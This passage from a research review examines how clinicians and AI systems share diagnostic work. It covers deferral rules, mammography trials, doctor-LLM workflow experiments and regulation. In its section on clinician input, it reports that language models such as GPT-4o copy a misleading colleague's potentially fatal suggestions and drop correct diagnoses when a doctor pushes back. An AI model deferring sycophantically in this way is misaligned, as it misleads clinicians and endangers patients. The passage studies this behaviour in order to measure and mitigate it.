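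| Tuberculosis, program 3 | 89.2% / 67.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis, program 5 | 91.8% / 71.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% |

The most impressive result is in the third row, which compares CoDoC with double reading, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC did slightly better on both measures and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

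The benefit in the first row is less clear. About 16 in 1,000 of these women had cancer, so for every 1,000 women, CoDoC would find about one more cancer than the program alone and cause about 21 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as an improvement because their test allows a loss of up to five points in specificity. The New York sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the radiologists each found 29 and the program found 26.

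For tuberculosis, CoDoC significantly improved specificity for three of five commercial programs, but not for the two strongest. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test patients themselves and defer in up to ten separate score ranges, yet it still gained almost nothing on those two programs. The radiologists may well have been right about some of the patients these programs got wrong, but no one could tell which from the score. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays radiologists to read deferred cases.

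### Simulated pathways in breast screening

Many countries already use two readers and an arbiter for breast screening, so a hospital has more choices than passing a case to one person. In 2024, researchers in the Australian state of Victoria compared several pathways on the same 149,105 past screening visits. Their software had a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.0%, compared with 66.3% and 95.6% for the average radiologist. It was better than most individual readers but less sensitive than two readers with an arbiter.

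| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, third if they disagree (current) | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| Program alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| Program replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Program decides the highest and lowest scores, radiologists read the rest as now | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| Triage: one radiologist reads the low scores, two or three read the rest | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

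The second-reader pathway found 33 more cancers than the current system and recalled 354 fewer healthy women. A human still reads every woman's images, and the pathway is closer to a vote between human and machine than to deferral. The pathway in which the program decides the cases with extreme scores is deferral with two thresholds. Leibig and colleagues (2022) call this design decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. This pathway found 25 more cancers than the current system and recalled 779 fewer healthy women, but no radiologist would look at the images for most women.

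Triage did worse than the current system because it removed a second opinion from 90% of the readings without replacing it with the program's. The simulation assumed that the radiologists didn't see the program's result. If they did see it, and accepted its correction in 15% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, triage would match the current system. A large Swedish trial has used a form of triage in live screening, with radiologists able to see the program's advice.

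The estimated gain from the second-reader pathway may be too high. The researchers gave the simulated arbiter a 97.5% chance of recognising any disputed cancer, the rate achieved by Victoria's real arbiters. But the real arbiters saw cancers that one radiologist had already spotted. A cancer that only the program flagged may be harder for a person to confirm.

In other simulations, too, a program could replace one of the two readers, but some of the saved work moved to an arbiter. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), which used 275,900 cases from two countries, human workload fell by 30–45%, but the share of cases that went to an arbiter rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The choice of which reader to replace also matters. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (2024), the second readers were more experienced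 and more accurate than the first, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when the program replaced the second reader. Replacing either reader cut the reading by about half.

A simulation can only reuse the opinions that radiologists gave under the old system. The GEMINI study, described in The ASCO Post, used a program live while screening 10,889 British women and also simulated other workflows for the same women.

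### How dividing the cases changes the work

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as taking over part of it. In the worked example, the clinician was 81% accurate on doubtful cases when she saw them mixed in with 800 easier ones. A day of only doubtful scans may tire her, and she may lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. Or she may do better, because she has more time for each one. If her accuracy on these cases fell by 15 points, deferral would bring no gain. We can't tell from the Victorian simulation which is more likely, a fall or an improvement.

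Sorting patients also changes how common the disease is among the scans each radiologist reads. In Victoria, the tenth of visits with the highest scores contained 82% of the cancers. A radiologist who read only those would see cancer about eight times as often as before. One who read only the other nine tenths, as the single readers do in triage, would see it in roughly 2 visits per 1,000 instead of 9. Psychologists have found that when targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, so a lone reader of low-risk scans might miss cancers that she would have caught in a mixed set. The researchers acknowledge that they left this effect out.

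### When the patients change

A deferral rule depends on how accurate the clinician and the machine were on past patients, and either's accuracy can change. When Dvijotham and colleagues tried their British and American mammography program at a new American screening centre, the program did clearly worse. After tuning on local records, CoDoC sent more cases to radiologists and again beat both the program and the radiologists. It was 6.9 points more sensitive than the radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2). The tuning set contained 139 cancers, but the researchers report that CoDoC still beat both the program and the radiologists when they used only 40 local cases.

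CoDoC also adapted to differences between patients that were not among its inputs, such as age. In the British data, the program's specificity for women over 70 was much lower than the first reader's, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases. This recovered much of the lost specificity but didn't bring it up to the reader's level. CoDoC handles two women with the same score in the same way, even if the program is reliable for one and not for the other.

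New clinicians are a smaller problem, at least in this study. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose opinions were not in its training data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the harder problem of updating the deferral rule as cases arrive and the available experts change.

Updating requires new records, but under deferral the program decides the cases it is confident about alone, so nobody records what a clinician would have said about them. If the program starts to fail on those cases, the hospital has no clinician's opinion to compare it with. The hospital could send a random sample of them to clinicians, though this would use up some of the time saved.

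### Why the best rule is hard to find

Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that achieving synergy through deferral is, in general, computationally infeasible. A deferral rule has to choose between the clinician and the machine before anyone knows which will be right, and the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of facts in the record. A record with 30 yes-or-no facts allows more than a billion kinds of patient, and a rule could send each kind to either partner.

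The result concerns the general problem, so a hospital may still find a rule that is good enough for its own patients. CoDoC makes the search easy by using only the program's score and ignoring everything else in the record. This may partly explain why it failed with the two strongest tuberculosis programs, since a rule that also used, say, the patient's age might have found cases worth passing to the clinician.

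Even a perfect rule would have only one partner decide each case. In the worked example, the machine is wrong about 32 of the 800 patients it is confident about, and no clinician sees them. One of those patients might have mentioned a new lump, a fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Sending all 800 to the clinician would be worse, because she would get 112 of them wrong. To catch the 32 without adding those errors, both partners would have to judge the same patient and combine what they know.

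## Designing the exchange when both judge the same case

When a clinician and a machine both judge the same patient, somebody has to decide who answers first, how much each sees of the other's reasoning, and what happens when they disagree. In the first GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors had a chatbot but no instructions, so these choices were left to them. They scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did alone. Later experiments have tested whether a better-designed exchange closes that gap.

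### A trial of who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six cases and the 19-point marking scheme from that trial. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training, each completed as many cases as they could in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each small group of doctors to one of two workflows:

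1. **Model first (27 doctors).** The doctor pastes in the case and reads the model's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing her own answer.
2. **Doctor first (43 doctors).** The doctor writes an answer using ordinary references, then pastes in the case together with her answer. She reads the model's analysis and either keeps or revises what she wrote.

In both workflows, the system could then produce a table of all the diagnoses, showing whether each came from the doctor, the model or both, with short comments on the evidence for and against it. The doctor could also question the model. When one doctor pointed out that a patient the model had called feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F, the model corrected itself.

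| | Average score | Gain over doctors alone, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Doctor first | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| Model alone | 87% | – |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone, apparently the median of 89.5% rounded up.)

Both workflows produced augmentation but not synergy. The doctors' shortfall against the model could be due to chance, since the model's score comes from only 30 answers. The doctors closed roughly 60–80% of the gap with the model, compared with 11% in the earlier trial.

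Everett and colleagues credit this improvement to tailoring the model for collaboration. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that a facilitator showed every doctor how to paste in the whole case, so they all saw a full answer from the model. Many doctors in the earlier trial probably never did. No group pasted the cases into ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the comparison table helped. The doctors also had more experience with generative AI, since 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The "doctors alone" score comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, so that group's gain includes any improvement they would have made by reconsidering the case without advice.

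The three-point difference between the workflows could easily be chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points or more. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. In the doctor-first group, the score on these parts rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the model's analysis and fell in 12 (about one case in twelve).

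Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's answer is more persuasive when a doctor reads it before forming her own view. They found clearer evidence that the doctor's answer influences the model. In the doctor-first workflow, the model received the case and the doctor's answer in the same message, though it was told to analyse the case before considering the answer. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's "independent" analysis 48% of the time when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

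### When the clinician's opinion sways the model

Some of the same researchers then studied this effect directly. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models. They ran some models at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, for a total of 21 versions. Each version answered from the case alone, and again after reading a simulated colleague's opinion. Expert opinions included the right diagnosis in their list of diagnoses, while misleading ones left it out and recommended next steps that could delay care or harm the patient.

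The expert's opinion raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20 percentage points, though a model could achieve this gain just by copying the expert's list. The misleading opinion lowered the share by 5 points on average and by 30 for GPT-4o. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the misleading colleague's potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

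A model that copies is a poor check on its partner, and it also makes their agreement less informative. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is right about 70% of 1,000 patients and a model about 80%, with independent errors. Now suppose instead that the model simply repeats the doctor's answer half the time. (The figures are invented.)

| | Cases where they agree | Share of agreements that are right | Doctor's errors the model contradicts |
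|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 620 | 90% | 240 |
| Model that copies half the time | 810 | 78% | 120 |

The doctor with the copying model hears "I agree" more often and has less reason to believe it.

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a simulated doctor argued with the model about its diagnosis:

| Model | Switches when wrong and the doctor argues for the right diagnosis | Switches when right and the doctor argues for a plausible wrong one |
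|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

A good partner would score high in the first column and low in the second. GPT-4o changed its answer for nearly everyone who disagreed, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning ignored most valid corrections. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently, but a hospital could run the same test on the model it plans to use.

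Two of the remedies they tested worked fairly well. The first was to add a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the misleading opinion had cut the share of answers containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The added sentence closed that gap and kept the benefit of expert opinions. The second remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32% to 5% and retained 73% of the helpful ones. The researchers also recommend that models whose answers are easily swayed produce an answer before the doctor's opinion is entered.

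### Recording the clinician's view first

A doctor who writes down her own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. The hospital also gets the record of first judgements it needs to work out its clinicians' reliance patterns. It is less clear that writing an answer first protects her from bad advice.

In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, first alone and then with a program's advice. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts crossed it to follow the program only 67 times. They corrected an error 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times, so following the advice introduced more errors than it corrected, even though every expert had committed to an answer first. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

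Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's may also benefit less from good advice. Two findings suggest this. The model-first group made better diagnoses and chose better next steps, and Agarwal's radiologists were reluctant to move far from their own estimates. If the machine is usually right, this loss could outweigh the protection against its errors.

A hospital can get two independent opinions by controlling what the doctor and the model each see. The software would give the model only the case, hide its answer until the doctor had entered hers, and then show both. This would prevent either from influencing the other before the comparison, whereas Everett's doctor-first workflow hid the model's answer from the doctor but showed the doctor's answer to the model. The doctor would still have to decide what to do if the two answers disagreed.

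### Showing how sure the machine is

A doctor could override the machine more selectively if she knew which of its answers were doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of showing doctors this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models by different developers.

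The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few randomised results in which a small change to the display improved doctors' answers. But half the advice was wrong, far more than a usable program would give, so a warning had more chances to help. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure.

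The traffic light turns green on a wrong answer when all the models make the same mistake, and language models often fail on the same items. A hospital should therefore check how often green-lit answers are wrong for its own patients.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the doctor check the machine's reasoning and reject it when it is faulty. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

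The AI was right 73% of the time, so the average effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. That threshold is low, but explanations would help some patients and harm others. Average accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a missed rash.

Other experiments with students had less favourable results. In a trial with 111 novices, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

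Experienced doctors may cope better, depending on the format of the advice. In the 2026 paper *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short history. A control group had no AI help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4 alone | Doctors' gain over no help, in points (95% confidence interval) | Doctors followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
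|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, explained step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column cover cases where the explanation was sound and cases where it was not.)

The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did best, and they accepted wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot errors. Part of the gain arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it explained itself step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, though this left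 out the cases where the advice differed most. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

Experience doesn't fully protect doctors either. CORA's sources sometimes misled dermatology doctors, most of whom had at least four years' experience after training. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an older experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians judged patients with respiratory failure. There too, explanations didn't reliably keep clinicians from being misled.

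### Prompts for a second look

A forcing prompt makes the doctor stop before she accepts an answer, for example by asking her to name a finding that doesn't fit. The evidence is mixed. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forcing prompts reduced overreliance on AI, while *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a controlled trial in which forcing strategies failed to reduce bias in diagnostic reasoning.

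A prompt on every case can make a doctor equally suspicious of all the machine's answers. If the machine is right for 90% of patients, she then has nine chances to reject good advice for every chance to reject bad advice. She also loses time on each prompt, and may soon click through them without reading.

A selective prompt avoids much of this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and a warning light flags 150 cases, including 70 of those errors. A doctor who rechecks only the flagged cases will find the program wrong in 47% of them, compared with 10% if she rechecked every case. But 30 errors remain among the 850 unflagged cases, which she may now check less carefully. The traffic light in Qazi's trial is a prompt of this kind, so that trial is also the best recent evidence for second looks. A disagreement between the doctor's recorded answer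 and the machine's could also trigger a second look, and detecting it takes no extra work.

### Options instead of a verdict

Some designers would rather have the machine offer several possibilities than a single answer, so that the doctor keeps thinking. A plain list of diagnoses may not achieve this. In Spitzer's study, the radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses gained little, and when the first one was wrong they still chose it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it.

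A list of treatments may work differently, because several treatments can be reasonable at once. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* reports an experiment in which doctors considered whether to change the current plan for a patient with hip arthritis or back pain. They saw either one alternative or two to four. The results challenge a well-known 1995 study, which suggested that extra options make doctors more likely to keep the current plan.

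The machine can also suggest questions or tests while the doctor can still act on them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a program that listened to a simulated visit and made suggestions as the doctor gathered information. The study reported signs of overreliance, so early advice carries some of the same risk as a verdict.

In an older approach, the program criticises the doctor's plan without proposing its own. Everett and colleagues trace this to ATTENDING, a program from 1983. The doctor still has the first idea, but the approach works only if the program does not simply adopt the plan it is supposed to criticise. Many of the models in Lopez's study partly adopted the doctor's plan.

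### Learning how the machine fails

The freestyle chess winners knew which positions each of their engines misjudged. General training in AI does not teach doctors which cases a model misjudges. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with such training could consult a language model if they wished. Those who got advice with errors scored 14 points lower than those who got error-free advice.

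More specific training would show doctors cases that their own program gets wrong and let them practise spotting the pattern. There is little direct evidence that this works in medicine. The lessons can also become outdated when the program changes. A doctor who had learned that GPT-4o changes its answer whenever she argues would have had to unlearn this when GPT-5 with extended reasoning arrived. The training is better suited to pathology and radiology programs that stay the same for years.

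### Where the patient enters

All these experiments treat the exchange as one between clinician and machine, although the patient supplies most of the information and lives with the result. In *Reimagining Healthcare Teams*, James, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose a diagnostic team of patient, clinician and AI. They wrote the brief for AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, but it is not the agency's official position.

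Their example is Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old with high blood pressure whose smart watch has warned her three times in a month about an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt fine and doesn't trust the watch, so she told nobody until her yearly check-up. Her heart tracing at the visit is normal, but her sister has atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that comes and goes, and Ms. Hopkins asks whether she needs more tests. The watch has recorded what happened between visits, and Ms. Hopkins knows her family history and how much testing she wants. The doctor has to judge how far to trust the watch.

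The AHRQ brief sets out five principles for such a team: shared goals, clear roles, mutual trust, effective communication, and measurable processes and outcomes. The goals are based on the patient's values and circumstances, and the clinician is responsible for making everyone's role clear. In a two-way exchange, the clinician tells the AI what the patient said. In a three-way exchange, the patient also exchanges information with the AI directly.

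Calling the AI a team member is partly a figure of speech, because in the brief's own table, the AI's contribution to "shared goals" is that the clinician recommends using an algorithm. Still, under the scheme, the patient needs to speak before the program ranks any treatments. That would also address the main worry about paternalism with Watson.

Patients need more protection from wrong AI advice than doctors do. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports a study of skin diagnosis in which lay people tended to trust the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice its mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI), which discusses the same 2026 study, suggests that AI should help patients arrive with their observations, uncertainties and questions. A patient who arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis may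 influence the doctor, who may then pass the idea on to a second model.

In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from the doctors' notes which patients had done so. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, although the result would be the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

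### What American and European rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's rules for devices. The agency published its current interpretation in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January 2026. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four criteria:

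1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them, in the words of the law as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces it.

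Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it has to meet the rules for medical devices. Programs that read X-rays fail the first criterion, however well they explain their results. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients does not qualify.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the agency now also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Both considerations fit the evidence, since a doctor with two minutes to act cannot check much. In a more permissive change, reported by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce the device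 rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Spitzer's results suggest that this change loses little, since a list of five did not make doctors more critical.

The weakness of the fourth criterion is that a developer could meet it without measuring how often clinicians catch the program's errors, because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The doctors in the CORA study could open every source and still accepted wrong answers.

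The European Union's AI Act comes closer to identifying the problem. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. But the article sets no standard for how well they oversee, so compliance doesn't show that users correct the system's errors. A program could offer a clear override button and still have users who are wrong in most of their overrides, as the knee radiologists were.

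These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which include medical devices. The European Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026. A separate revision of the medical device rules could still make those rules the main framework instead, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains.

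## Trials and observation in working clinics

Rules that require human oversight assume that clinicians with patients waiting will use a machine's advice sensibly. Trials in working clinics can test this and show whether patients did better afterwards, which experiments on stored cases can't. Nearly all of these trials, though, compare clinicians with and without the machine.

### Prompting conversations in cancer clinics

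Most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about what they want from treatment. One reason is that oncologists recognise fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6–12 months. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a way of prompting these conversations with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania. The program and the clinician divided the work as follows:

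1. Every Thursday, the program estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week, using the electronic record.
2. Each clinician received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all of at least 10%. The list described them only as patients who might benefit from a conversation.
3. The clinician could opt out of a reminder for any patient. If she did nothing, she got a text message on the morning of the appointment.
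4. She decided whether to have the conversation, which explored what the patient understood about the illness and wanted from treatment.

A weekly email also told clinicians how many of these conversations they had held recently and how they compared with their colleagues.

The program therefore selected which patients the clinician was reminded about, and the clinician decided what to do next. This is simpler than the arrangement Parikh described in his 2019 talk, in which the algorithm revises its forecast using the clinician's opinion. According to Levins, Parikh said that the researchers in one randomised trial, probably this one, thought of the AI as an advanced decision support tool. Parikh also wanted to find out what people and machines are each good at, "because it's likely those are two different things". Here they are different, because a program can rank every patient on next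 week's schedule but a clinician has to talk to frightened families.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All the clinics began without the prompts, and every four weeks a few more, in random order, started to receive them. Clinics still waiting served as controls. The program also ran in those clinics without displaying prompts, so the researchers could compare patients with similar risks.

For high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation at 3.6% of appointments without the prompts and 15.2% with them, an adjusted increase of 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the effect lasted, with rates of 3.4% and 13.5% after 40 weeks.

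It is less clear how much the forecasts contributed. With the prompts in place, clinicians held 752 of their 1,262 recorded conversations with patients the program had not flagged. The lists may have led them to think about prognosis more generally, as the researchers suggest, or the emails may have pushed them to hold more conversations with everyone. Clinicians had received a different version of the weekly email before the prompts began, so feedback alone probably does not explain the whole increase. But the trial tested the lists, texts and emails together. Comparing the program's lists with ones a clinic drew up by a simple rule, such as including everyone whose cancer had spread, would show whether the forecasts were worth having.

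The program also made many errors that clinicians could have corrected. By the end of follow-up, 35% of the patients it had flagged had died, and 622 of the 1,417 deaths were among patients it had not flagged. Most flagged appointments had no recorded conversation. Clinicians may have skipped some conversations out of good judgement and others for lack of time. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of flagged patients whom clinicians spoke to with those of flagged patients they did not.

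The effect on later care is uncertain. Among patients who died, 10.4% received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days without the prompts, and 7.5% did with them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57), which suggests a very large effect, but the raw figures give about 0.70, so most of the apparent effect comes from the adjustment for clinic and time period. The prompts made no clear difference to deaths in hospital, intensive care, hospice enrolment or length of hospice stay. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17, so the later deaths had no comparison group from the same months. The researchers didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life.

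A later trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024), tested prompts for clinicians, patients or both among 4,450 high-risk patients. Prompting both clinicians and patients produced what the researchers call a marginal improvement in recorded conversations over a comparison group that also received an intervention.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

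In the Swedish MASAI trial, a program scored each mammogram and assigned it to one or two radiologists based on the score. It also marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists decided which women to recall, and the program never cleared anyone by itself.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

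| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the simulated Victorian version of triage, where radiologists didn't see the program's results, sensitivity fell.

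Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because a program could find more slow, harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. Their best estimate was a 12% reduction, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The program stayed within the 20% limit, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

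The rise in sensitivity is easy to overrate because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not finding that cancer helped the woman. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The second figure is imprecise, but it suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis.

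Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless, so overdiagnosis seems less likely to be the main explanation. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 versus 48), though these differences could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

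The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

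The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious ones, the radiologist first read the images without help. If she saw nothing wrong, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups differed from the start. The program rated 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53% of the control group's, so radiologists had used it more often on easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between pairs of radiologists, with a considerable effect on the results:

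| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the increase in cancers found was 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). A check that should have shown no difference if the adjustment worked found a difference of only 0.8%, although the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reasonable evidence of augmentation and agrees with the Swedish trial, but unlike a randomised result, it depends on the adjustment. More than half of the additional cancers were still confined to the ducts, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the program.

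PRAIM also recorded some of what happened when radiologists and the program disagreed. The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, about 12% of all cancers in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up could show how many of the women concerned had cancer.

Disagreements in the other direction led to a cancer diagnosis much less often. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the program had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one in 95, compared with about one in seven for all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group, and 15% fewer recalls. Whether those readings are worthwhile depends on the weight given to finding 20 cancers,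 against nearly 1,900 false alarms and the time needed to read about 155,000 mammograms.

### A safety check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In early 2025 Penda gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at the design.

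Clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that she may ignore, and a red alert stays on the screen until she acknowledges it, after which she can change her plan or keep it.

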